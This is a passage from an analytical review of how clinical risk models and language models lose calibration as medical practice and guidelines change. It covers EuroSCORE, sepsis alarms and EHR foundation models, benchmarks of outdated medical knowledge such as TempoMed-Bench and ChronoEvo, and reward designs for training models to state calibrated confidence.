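The weights $\beta$ determine how patients rank by risk. The intercept $\alpha$ adds the same amount to every patient's total, so it only sets the overall level of risk. Suppose surgery gets safer and every patient's odds of dying fall to a third of what they were, but the hospital keeps the old formula. Patients with predicted risks of 40%, 20% and 5% now have true risks of about 18%, about 8% and less than 2%. The predictions are all far too high, but the patients are still in the right order, so AUROC barely changes.

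Statisticians check for two separate faults. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate, and the old surgery formula would fail that check badly. The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are suitably spread out, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a predicted risk near 100% in a group where 75% of patients have the event. The surgery formula would still have a slope of 1, because its log-odds are all wrong by the same amount.

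When doctors act on a risk threshold, they need accurate risk estimates, not just a correct ranking of patients. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a rule that suggests a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overestimates risk, many men will get biopsies they don't need, even if it ranks them perfectly.

### Heart surgery and kidney injury

EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Its developers used data from 13,302 patients in eight European countries, collected between September and December 1995, according to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of the score's predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start of that period, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients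 died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, but mortality had fallen to 2.8%.

At the end of that period, a surgeon who quoted the average score would have told a patient that the risk of death was about 1 in 13, when it was actually about 1 in 36. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, with no systematic decline.

The prediction rose because patients were older on average and more of them had recently had a heart attack. The researchers suggested that surgeons had become more willing to operate on such patients as anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. The score included the extra risk factors but not the better care. Deaths fell from 73% of the predicted number to 37%, so patients with the same score were roughly half as likely to die at the end of the study period as at the start.

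*Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers a national series of operations from 2002 to 2016, shows the same pattern in the two oldest age groups. The first row below comes from the British and Irish data, and the other two come from this series.

| Patients | Predicted and observed deaths, first year | Predicted and observed deaths, last year | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, 2001–2011 | 5.6%, 4.1% | 7.6%, 2.8% | 1.4, then 2.7 |
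| Aged 70–79, 2002–2016 | 7.9%, 5.1% | 10.6%, 3.0% | 1.5, then 3.5 |
| Aged 80 and over, 2002–2016 | 14.2%, 8.9% | 15.0%, 4.4% | 1.6, then 3.4 |

A revised score, EuroSCORE II, came out in 2012 with better calibration and about the same discrimination. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* reports that the EuroSCORE developers have recently produced a third version. Newer algorithms seem to have the same problem. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of UK heart surgery from 2012 to 2019 in which five machine-learning models also performed worse over time.

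The Veterans Affairs kidney-injury study mentioned earlier is a cleaner experiment because it compares several kinds of model on the same patients. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from the 2003 admissions and tested them on each of the next nine years without updating them. Discrimination held steady, with a c-statistic around 0.75, and only calibration worsened. If a model had kept predicting the 2003 rate of 7.7% on average, its predictions would have been about a quarter too high by 2012, when the rate was 6.2%.

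The overestimate grew year by year in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the neural network and the random forest (which averages many decision trees). Davis and colleagues linked the general overestimate to the falling rate of kidney injury, and the differences between models to changes in how patient characteristics related to the outcome.

*Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018) found much the same for deaths within 30 days of admission, using models built on 2006 admissions. The thesis behind both studies, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), adds that one logistic regression model for mortality, which had a penalty on large weights, was an exception and drifted no more than the random forest did. It still concludes that regression models need more frequent checks.

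This evidence alone is not enough to choose a model type. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmission with the opposite ranking. In later periods, logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1, while the slopes of tree-based models were between 0.88 and 0.93. The two results may not conflict, because a slope measures how spread out the predictions are, and the overestimate in the kidney study is mostly about their level.

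### When the hospital changes its records

A model can also lose its ability to rank patients by risk if the format of its input data changes. The standard example comes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. To protect privacy, the public version shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, so researchers had normally split the patients into training and test sets without regard to the year. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, got permission to use the real years. They used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict which patients would die during the stay.

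In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045, so a model that took those codes as inputs no longer received heart rate under the old code. The AUROC of a random forest fell by as much as 0.29, even though the researchers retrained it every year on all the earlier data. The drop was 0.13 for logistic regression and about 0.2 for two neural networks.

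Nestor and colleagues then had experts group the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes counted as heart rate. The random forest's largest drop shrank to 0.06 and logistic regression's to 0.01. One of the neural networks still dropped by 0.13, so the new codes were not the only cause.

Random splits hid much of this. With the original codes, the random forest scored 0.82 when training and test patients came from the same mix of years, but averaged 0.76 on later years. With the grouped concepts, it scored 0.86 and 0.85, respectively.

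A later study of the same hospital found a similar weakness in sepsis alarms. In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the news site STAT, Yang, Karstens and colleagues built models that imitated the products of two companies, Epic and Dascena. The Epic-style models used more than 40 kinds of input, including diagnosis codes, while the Dascena-style models used only age and six vital signs. The researchers trained both kinds on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients up to 2019.

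| Inputs | Model | AUROC, 2008–2010 | AUROC, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic-style | Recurrent neural network | 0.729 | 0.525 |
| Epic-style | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.626 |
| Epic-style, no diagnosis codes | Recurrent neural network | 0.716 | 0.671 |
| Epic-style, no diagnosis codes | Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.633 |
| Dascena-style | Recurrent neural network | 0.723 | 0.707 |
| Dascena-style | Logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.640 |

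An AUROC of 0.525 is close to chance. The hospital had switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes in October 2015, and a model trained on the old codes could not use the new ones. The codes had added almost nothing even in a random split, where the neural network scored 0.787 with them and 0.783 without.

Yang and colleagues call the code change a major cause of the decline. That is convincing for the neural network, but logistic regression lost 0.08 both with and without the codes, so something else also contributed. Another possible cause is the definition of sepsis, because the study dates onset partly by when doctors order cultures and antibiotics. In later years, doctors took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12. The later models were therefore predicting a slightly different event.

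These models were imitations of the commercial products, and nobody retrained them, though a hospital might. Both Boston studies report their main results as AUROC, which doesn't measure how far the predicted percentages strayed from the actual rates.

### Alarms at two German hospitals

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) also checked calibration in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They built six models, for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at a community hospital and at a heart and diabetes centre, with over 370,000 cases in total. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on 2018 to 2021 at the community hospital and 2019 to 2021 at the heart centre. AUROC did not change significantly for any of the six, even during the pandemic.

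At the community hospital, calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, and the higher predicted risks no longer matched the observed rates. At the heart centre, there was only a slight shift for sepsis. Predictions of kidney injury stayed well calibrated at both hospitals, even when the researchers cut its sample size or incidence to match the rarer conditions. They suspect that the difference comes from how the conditions were labelled. They labelled kidney injury using fixed criteria based largely on laboratory values, but took the delirium and sepsis labels from discharge codes, which depend on how staff fill in the paperwork.

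The average calibration error (ECE) did not clearly rise in any of the six models. This is only weak evidence that they stayed calibrated, because the condition affects about 2% of patients. Nearly all patients get a low predicted risk, so the few high predictions, where the calibration curves showed errors, have little effect on the average.

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues conclude that the shift had no effect on clinical usefulness, but their alert counts cast some doubt on this. At the community hospital, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2% between 2018 and 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Staff therefore received about 10 alerts per case of sepsis, up from about 7.

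The reason this doesn't register as a loss lies in the measure, which is called net benefit. With $N$ patients, $TP$ true alerts, $FP$ false alerts and an alert threshold of $t$, it is

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

At the sepsis threshold of 2.67%, one missed case counts as much as 36 false alerts, so an extra 53 false alerts per 1,000 patients count as much as missing one or two cases. A doctor might accept that trade-off, but a nurse who answers the alerts may not, and staff who see too many false alerts start to ignore them.

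### Whether models trained on whole records hold up better

A foundation model learns general patterns from a large body of data before being given a specific task. For health records, the data are usually sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests. A model that has learned general patterns across patients could plausibly handle change better than one that counts individual codes.

The most direct test is *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used Stanford hospital records from 2009 to 2012 to train a model to predict each patient's codes for the next day. They then froze the model and fitted a logistic regression to its summaries of patients to predict four outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, transfer to intensive care, and readmission within 30 days. They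 compared this with a logistic regression fitted to counts of codes, and tested both on patients admitted up to 2021.

The foundation model discriminated better than the ordinary regression on every outcome except readmission. For long stays, its AUROC fell by an average of 1.3% in later years, compared with 4.5% for the regression. For intensive care in 2017 to 2021, the declines were 3.3% for the foundation model and 8.0% for the regression. For readmission, the foundation model's AUROC fell more, by 7.3% compared with 4.4%.

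The foundation model had no such advantage in calibration. Guo and colleagues call the results "heterogeneous" and acknowledge that it could be worse calibrated than the ordinary regression. In 2017 to 2021, it was also worse calibrated for long stays and deaths than neural networks trained directly on each task. A likely reason is that the last step was still a logistic regression fitted to outcomes from 2009 to 2012. That step carries over the event rates of those years, however well the foundation model summarizes the patient.

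Guo and colleagues increased the training set from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients. Discrimination improved with size for the transformer, the type of network language models use, but calibration improved only in some cases. The larger sets also included later years, up to 2019, so part of the gain in discrimination may come from more recent data.

Follow-up work has mostly addressed other questions. *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2023) tested a newer Stanford model at hospitals in Toronto and Boston, where its ECE was significantly better than that of a standard tree-based method. The researchers divided the data by patient and not by date, so the result concerns a change of hospital rather than change over time. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing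 and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models on data from more than 6 million patients and found worse calibration when labelled data were scarce. A hospital that wants to refit a model to its latest year of patients may well have little labelled data.

Language models could help with coding changes, because the words "heart rate" stay the same when the item number changes. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* compares general-purpose text models with the newer Stanford model for representing patient records. Researchers would have to train both on early years and compare their calibration year by year to find out whether the text models also stay calibrated longer.

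The German study offers only indirect evidence about predictions made from clinical notes. Its risk models used both notes and test results. A small language model, TinyBERT, picked out disorders in the notes, and a second program translated them into diagnosis codes. As with the models that used no text, discrimination lasted but calibration sometimes didn't. The notes were one input among many, so we can't tell whether they made the predictions more or less stable. A language model fine-tuned on notes to predict outcomes directly might also behave differently.

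### What carries over to answering questions

A model that predicts whether its own answers are correct would become overconfident if its accuracy were lower on newer questions and its confidence stayed the same, just as EuroSCORE's predicted death rates became too high when the actual death rate fell.

In both Boston studies, models looked better when tested on random splits of the data than on later patients. A set of medical questions that mixes old and new material could hide a language model's decline in the same way, so evaluators should report results by year.

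The stable discrimination in the kidney and heart studies is much less likely to carry over to language models. Discrimination held in those studies because risk fell across broad groups of patients, which left most patients in the same order. A revised guideline can make just the high-confidence answers wrong, as in the earlier worked example. The sepsis network that lost its diagnosis codes is a closer comparison, because its ranking of patients got worse along with its calibration.

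Drift is also harder to notice in a question-answering model. Hospital records eventually show whether a patient died or had a kidney injury, but somebody has to check an answer about mammograms against current advice to know whether it was right.

Van Calster and colleagues point out that a useful risk model can spoil its own calibration, because doctors treat the patients it marks as high-risk, which prevents some of the predicted events and makes the predictions look too high. Question answering is easier in this respect, because a doctor who reads an answer doesn't change whether it was correct.

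Finally, the models in these studies stayed fixed between updates, whereas a company can change its chatbot at any time. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 took a radiology exam twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer to 25.5% of the questions. Some of those differences may come from randomness in how the model samples its answers. If calibration worsens in a hosted model, an evaluator needs a record of the exact version behind each answer to tell whether medicine or the model changed.

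## Testing models on medical knowledge that has changed

To test whether a model's answers are out of date, evaluators have to write questions, find the correct answers and date each answer. The test should show how often the model gives outdated advice and how confident it is when it does.

### Building a dated test

Every answer needs a source and the period in which it was correct. For the mammogram question, the USPSTF entries would be "50, every two years", valid from 2016 to April 2024, and "40, every two years", valid from April 2024. Evaluators who store only the newest answer will mark "50" and "35" as equally wrong. If they store both, they can see that a model that answers "50" probably learned the old advice, whereas "35" was never correct.

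If a model is shown one statement at a time and asked whether it agrees, the test has to include both current and outdated advice. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 195 current recommendations, mostly on HIV and diabetes, and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Testing it only on the current statements would have made it look up to date and hidden its tendency to agree with whatever it read. Because the researchers made up the outdated versions, their test measures whether a model can spot wrong advice, but gives little evidence of whether it remembers real advice that has expired.

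The test also needs questions whose answers stayed the same, ideally from the same document. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, uses the units that the reform did not change. For mammograms, the 2024 revision kept the two-year interval and the upper age limit of 74. If a model has learned to state low confidence whenever a question mentions screening, its answers would look sensible on the starting age, which did change, but the unchanged questions would show that it lowers its confidence indiscriminately.

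Developers should then choose a date before training starts and keep later material out of training, tuning and recalibration. That date must also fall after the base model's own knowledge cutoff, preferably by some months, because the cutoff is hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used text of different ages. Choosing too early a date inflates the results. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise outdated answers, and their scores were too high unless the test was restricted to years after the cutoff.

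Two medical benchmarks regularly add new cases. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns recent case reports into questions, with 239 physicians involved, and is updated twice a year. The best of the 26 models tested got 35.7% of the cases right. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online forums where verified doctors reply, and grades free-text answers against a checklist for each case. Of the 38 models tested, 84% did worse on cases from after their knowledge cutoff.

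That drop could mean that medical knowledge had changed, that the models had seen the older cases in training, or that the newer cases were harder. LiveMedBench can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't pair old and new answers. Its filter may also remove the most useful cases. It discards any case in which the doctor's advice contradicts the medical evidence it retrieves, so it probably removes cases where the advice was right in 2023 but is now outdated.

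Evaluators should report accuracy and calibration for each period, separately for changed and unchanged questions. Suppose the correct answers to 5% of a test's questions have changed, and a model states 90% confidence throughout. If it gets 92% of the unchanged questions right and 20% of the changed ones, its overall accuracy is 88.4%, less than two points below its confidence, even though it is 70 points too confident on the changed questions.

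### TempoMed-Bench and real guideline revisions

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built TempoMed-Bench from real guideline revisions. They searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and found 23,195 possible guidelines. A language model then removed those that weren't guidelines and linked the rest to earlier versions from the same organisation, which gave 3,411 guideline histories. Where the full text of both versions was available, a model extracted recommendations that had changed, and another model checked that the two versions addressed the same patients and the same decision. This left 721 pairs, and a model wrote one exam-style question for each.

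The options are the current answer, the outdated answer, two that were never correct and "I don't know". In one question, the model must decide whether a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver is obese. She isn't obese under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline, because her BMI is below 25. Under its 2024 guideline, she has "clinical obesity", because her waist measurement confirms excess fat and she has the other conditions.

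| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong | "I don't know" | Invalid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong option, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker model, made more errors of every kind, and 64% of its wrong choices were the outdated option. The two invented options may also be easier to rule out. The invalid replies probably have more to do with answer format than with medicine, since about 9% of replies from each of the three closed OpenAI models were invalid, while most open models gave almost none.

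Accuracy fell gradually as the year of the current guideline got later, without dropping sharply at the models' cutoff dates. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because newer recommendations appear less often in training text than older ones, which have had years of citations. If they are right, a warning that covers only changes made after the cutoff date would miss many outdated answers.

The absence of a sharp drop at the cutoff is weaker evidence than the decline. The 721 questions average about 38 per guideline year over 19 years, and a score of 70% on 38 questions has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. A moderate drop at the cutoff could easily go undetected.

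A model may also be able to guess the right answer about a guideline it has never seen. One of the printed questions asks how a radiotherapy department should replace its paper checklists. The team in the question already plans automatic data entry and alerts, and complains that static lists cause fatigue. The current answer recommends a dynamic checklist with automatic data entry and alerts, and the outdated one recommends "a basic electronic checklist". Someone who had read neither guideline could pick the right option. The instructions for writing the questions forbid this kind of clue, but the language model that wrote the questions evidently didn't always follow them.

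The same clues may distort the test of older knowledge. The researchers kept each patient's story and answer options and changed only the year, so that the outdated answer became the correct one. The models' accuracy on these historical questions was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones. The researchers suggest that the models may have forgotten the old guidelines, but the stories, which were written to fit the new guidelines, may also have led the models to the current answer despite the changed year.

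The researchers also took guidelines with exactly two versions and asked models whether each recommendation, old and new, agreed with the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers did so in 3.6% of cases and followed no consistent pattern in 78%.

This standard is very strict, because each case takes 54 answers. If one wrong answer breaks the pattern, a model with a 99% chance of getting each answer right would still fail about 42% of cases. Some early years may have no correct answer, since the organisation may not have published its first guideline by then. The experiment shows that models are unreliable about dates, but the 78% figure exaggerates how unreliable they are.

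Search tools gave limited help. The researchers connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical search tools, and to Biomni, a research agent. The changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.15 percentage points, for GPT-5 with Biomni on current questions, to a gain of 14.14, for GPT-5 with ToolUniverse on historical ones. That gain still left GPT-5 at 51.9%, up from 37.7%. On current questions, ToolUniverse raised GPT-5's accuracy from 79.7% to 85.3%, while GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about a point in either direction.

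(GPT-5's starting point of 79.7% doesn't match the 70.7% in the table. The likely reason is that the search experiment leaves out invalid and "I don't know" replies, because doing so raises the table's figure to about 80%.)

The paper attributes errors to conflicting search results, citing a question about follow-up after treatment for a stomach tumour. The model found the right guideline along with other documents and still answered wrongly. But the search record printed in the paper shows the guideline's abstract, which contains no follow-up schedule. If the model never opened the full text, it didn't have the answer.

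### Cochrane reviews that changed their verdict

Guidelines record what experts advise, which can change for reasons other than new evidence. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) instead used the abstracts of systematic reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that gathers the trials on a medical question and often updates its reviews. They used GPT-4o-mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions from reviews published between 2000 and January 2024.

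Reviewers had revisited 1,535 of the research questions at least once, and the verdict changed for 512 of them, which form a second set, MedChangeQA. In 2011, for example, reviewers could not determine whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019, they found that the antibiotics may do so, though the benefit could be small. Other verdicts became less certain. In 2014, reviewers strongly supported probiotics for preventing a dangerous bowel disease in premature babies, but in the 2023 update they called for more trials. Mistral 24B still answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review.

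Vladika and colleagues tested eight models without giving them any documents, and scored each model's 512 answers against both the old labels and the new ones. Six models scored better against the old labels. The exceptions were OLMo 2 and Llama 3.3, and Llama 3.3 scored clearly better against the new labels. The share of answers that matched the outdated labels ranged from 32.0% for OLMo 2 to 40.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers conclude that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge.

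This conclusion is too strong. With three labels to choose from, a model that guessed at random would pick the outdated one 33% of the time. On 512 questions, random guessing could produce rates from about 29% to 37%, and only DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Mistral 24B are clearly above that range.

A model's tendency to favor one answer also affects its scores. A model that always replied "supported" would match 43% of the new labels and 30% of the old ones, so it would seem current. One that always replied "not enough information" would match 31% of the new labels and 46% of the old ones, so it would seem outdated. The scores alone therefore don't show how common outdated memory is, although the Mistral example shows that it occurs, and Vladika and colleagues report seeing many cases when they read the models' explanations.

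The trend over time is more convincing. On the full set, the average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. The training cutoff can't explain this, because the models' training text ran into 2023. The researchers think that older findings have had longer to spread through news, websites and later studies, so they appear more often in the training text.

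They checked part of this explanation with OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training text. They counted how often each review's title appeared in that text, and the counts fell almost steadily with the year of publication. But they compared yearly averages and didn't test whether a model does better on the individual reviews that appear more often in its training text. Accuracy could also have fallen because the difficulty of the questions or the mix of verdicts changed over the years. Still, MedRevQA and TempoMed-Bench come from different sources, and both show accuracy falling well before the cutoff.

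The labels contain errors too. A physician and a researcher with a biomedical background checked 100 examples from the large set and accepted 95% of the questions and 92% of the labels. They corrected all 512 labels in the smaller set by hand. An 8% error rate is tolerable for comparing models, but it distorts measurements of calibration. A model that states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time would score about 88% against these labels and look seven points overconfident.

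Part of the problem is that GPT-4o-mini was instructed to choose "supported" or "refuted" even when the reviewers had low certainty in their conclusion. A model that answers "not enough information" to such a question may have interpreted the evidence correctly and still be marked wrong.

### Giving the model the new guideline

A model can get a revised recommendation wrong because it never learned the revision, or because it fails to apply a revision that it has in front of it. The October 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues was designed to tell these apart. Its test, ChronoEvo, has 1,709 changed recommendations in 12 categories, such as a new dose, a wider group of patients or a replaced treatment. Models write a recommendation in their own words under one of three conditions:

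- They receive the old recommendation and the relevant passages of the new guideline.
- They receive only the old recommendation and a request for current advice.
- They receive only the clinical topic.

When given only the topic, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Adding the old recommendation to the prompt tests whether expired text makes the model more likely to give outdated advice, as could happen when a doctor pastes in an old hospital protocol. The main text reports results only for the condition with the new evidence.

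In that condition, the researchers asked whether each answer recognised the change, whether it was clinically correct and whether it fully incorporated the revision. In the mammogram example, an answer that says "Screening can now start before 50" recognises the change. To fully incorporate the revision, it would also have to give the new starting age and everything else in the revision that affects who should have the test and how often.

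| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

All 14 models were better at recognising that a recommendation needed updating than at incorporating the new evidence. High recognition scores mean little here because the prompt tells the model that an older recommendation needs updating. Clinical correctness is a more useful measure for a doctor, and even the strongest model was wrong about one time in twelve when given the evidence.

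Few of the errors were simple repetitions of old advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers and more often left out a qualification or got the strength of the recommendation wrong.

GPT-5 extracted the changes, verified them and graded the answers, so its misreadings could have affected every stage of the study. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol regrade the Qwen3-4B answers, and it found nearly the same gap. They also had two surgeons assess 300 answers, a sample that included extra cases from selected types of revision. The surgeons judged that 92.3% of the answers recognised the change and 52.0% fully incorporated it. They considered 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect. The other 83 left something out but were not clinically incorrect, so an answer that doesn't fully incorporate a change is not necessarily dangerous.

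ChronoEvo isn't independent of TempoMed-Bench, because it started from the same 3,411 histories. ChronoEvo found that some linked documents weren't direct revisions of the same guideline, and rebuilt the histories with stricter rules. Its final set draws on 308 revisions for which the full text of both versions was available.

They also provide a split for anyone who wants to train on the data, with 1,367 changes for training, 171 for development and 171 for testing. All versions of a guideline stay in the same part, so a model can't learn a test answer from another edition. The data is split by guideline rather than by date, so developers who want to test calibration on later medical knowledge would have to add a date limit.

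### Why multiple choice may flatter a model

TempoMed-Bench includes the current answer among the options it gives the model, but patients and doctors don't usually supply options. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes evolveQA, a set of questions based on dated reports from two cloud-computing services and the World Health Organization. Accuracy fell by 6% to 31% on facts that had changed. Models often chose the current answer from a list but gave the outdated one when they had to write their own answer. GPT-5's 70.7% may therefore overstate how often it would give current advice without being shown options.

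TempoMed-Bench questions also name the guideline and its year, which tells the model which version to use. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) measures the effect of a similar hint by testing models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, each with and without a date. According to the summary in *ViAdminShift*, four open models preferred the old name in 4% to 10% of cases where they had also learned the new one, and adding one line with the date corrected 61% to 81% of these errors. The figures may not transfer to medical guidelines, which are more complicated than lists of office-holders, but the method does. A clinical test should ask each question in free text, once as a patient would put it and once with today's date.

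### None of these tests records confidence

TempoMed-Bench, MedRevQA, MedChangeQA and ChronoEvo all record a model's answers but not its confidence in them. The only confidence scores in ChronoEvo come from the models that verified the revisions and graded the answers. Wu and colleagues count endorsements, rejections and contradictions.

Studies that do measure confidence on medical questions have other aims. Tahermazandarani and colleagues studied missing information. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports calibration by model and language. For example, a Qwen model gave over 99% probability to its answer on 68.9% of the English questions but got only 65.6% of those right. Neither study compares changed answers with unchanged ones, so calibration on medical facts that have changed is largely unmeasured.

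The closest available evidence on calibration comes from the "I don't know" option in TempoMed-Bench. GPT-5 chose it for only 2.5% of questions and gave outdated advice for 15.1%, so it rarely expressed doubt when it should have. GPT-4o chose it for 36.7%. On the questions each model did answer, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time and GPT-5 80%. GPT-4o declined far more questions but was only three points more accurate on the rest, which suggests that its "I don't know" responses did not track its likely errors very well. However, an "I don't know" response shows only that a model's confidence fell below some unknown level, so we can't tell whether a model was 40% or 90% sure of the outdated answers it gave.

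Evaluators could easily add a request for a percentage after each answer to any of these tests, but getting enough questions is harder. GPT-5 chose a wrong option on about 18% of the TempoMed-Bench questions, or roughly 130 of the 721. That is enough for one overall calibration estimate, by the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 cases in the rarer category, but it averages only about seven wrong answers per guideline year. Evaluators would have to combine years into two or three periods, or collect several times as many revisions, to tell whether calibration gets worse after the cutoff.

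## Training a model to state its confidence

With enough marked questions, a developer who can change a model's weights can train it until its stated confidence roughly matches its accuracy. In supervised training, every example includes the confidence the model should write, and the model learns to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and confidence, a program scores the reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

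### Building targets for supervised training

Supervised training needs a target confidence for every answer, but nobody can observe the true one. A model that gives the right dose of a drug may have had a 95% or a 55% chance of getting it right, and the answer is marked correct either way. Developers therefore have to construct the target. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model's confidence can then be no better than that target.

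A common training target is the model's success rate when it answers the same question many times. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi et al., 2026) uses 10 answers per question to train models on questions about medical images, while *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) uses 50 for maths questions. If the model's true chance of answering correctly is 70%, the measured success rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with 10 answers and about 6 with 50.

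A success rate also gives every answer to a question the same target. If the model writes the right dose in seven of ten replies and a wrong dose in three, all ten get a target of 70%, so the examples don't teach the model to tell the right dose from the wrong one. Wang and colleagues average the success rate with the outcome of each reply (1 or 0), which gives 85% for the right replies and 35% for the wrong ones. The mean target over the ten replies is still 70%, and Wang and colleagues prove that the best confidence for the question as a whole doesn't change.

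The ordinary training loss for language models causes a different problem, because it treats numbers as unrelated words. If the target is 2 out of 10, the model gets no credit for writing 3 rather than 7. Senoglu and colleagues avoid this with a loss from an earlier method, ConfTuner. If the model gives probability $\pi_v$ to each score $v$ from 0 to $N$, and $a$ is the success rate, the loss is

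$$L = \sum_{v=0}^{N} \pi_v\left(a - \frac{v}{N}\right)^2$$

When the target is 2 out of 10, a model that always writes 3 has a loss of 0.01, and one that always writes 7 has a loss of 0.25.

The confidence targets depend on the answer key, whatever the training loss. A key that still lists 50 as the starting age for mammograms will produce high confidence targets for an outdated answer.

### A reward for honest confidence

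Reinforcement learning doesn't require a target confidence for each answer, only a mark of right or wrong. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this scheme, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence gets the same 0 as an admission of ignorance.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, address this by subtracting the Brier score from the reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

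$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

If the model states confidence $q$, a correct answer scores $1-(1-q)^2$, which equals $2q - q^2$, and a wrong one scores $-q^2$. At 90% confidence, a correct answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

Now suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct. The expected reward is

$$E[R] = p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ only lowers the expected score and is zero when $q = p$, so the best confidence to report is the true chance of being right. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the best answer to give is still the one most likely to be correct. An answer with an 80% chance of being right, reported at 80% confidence, scores 0.64 on average. One with a 50% chance, reported at 50%, scores 0.25 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer reported at zero confidence scores 0.

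However, RLCR gives a model less incentive to improve on hard questions than on easy ones. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With the plain reward for correctness, either improvement adds 0.10. A developer who uses RLCR should therefore check accuracy on the hardest questions separately.

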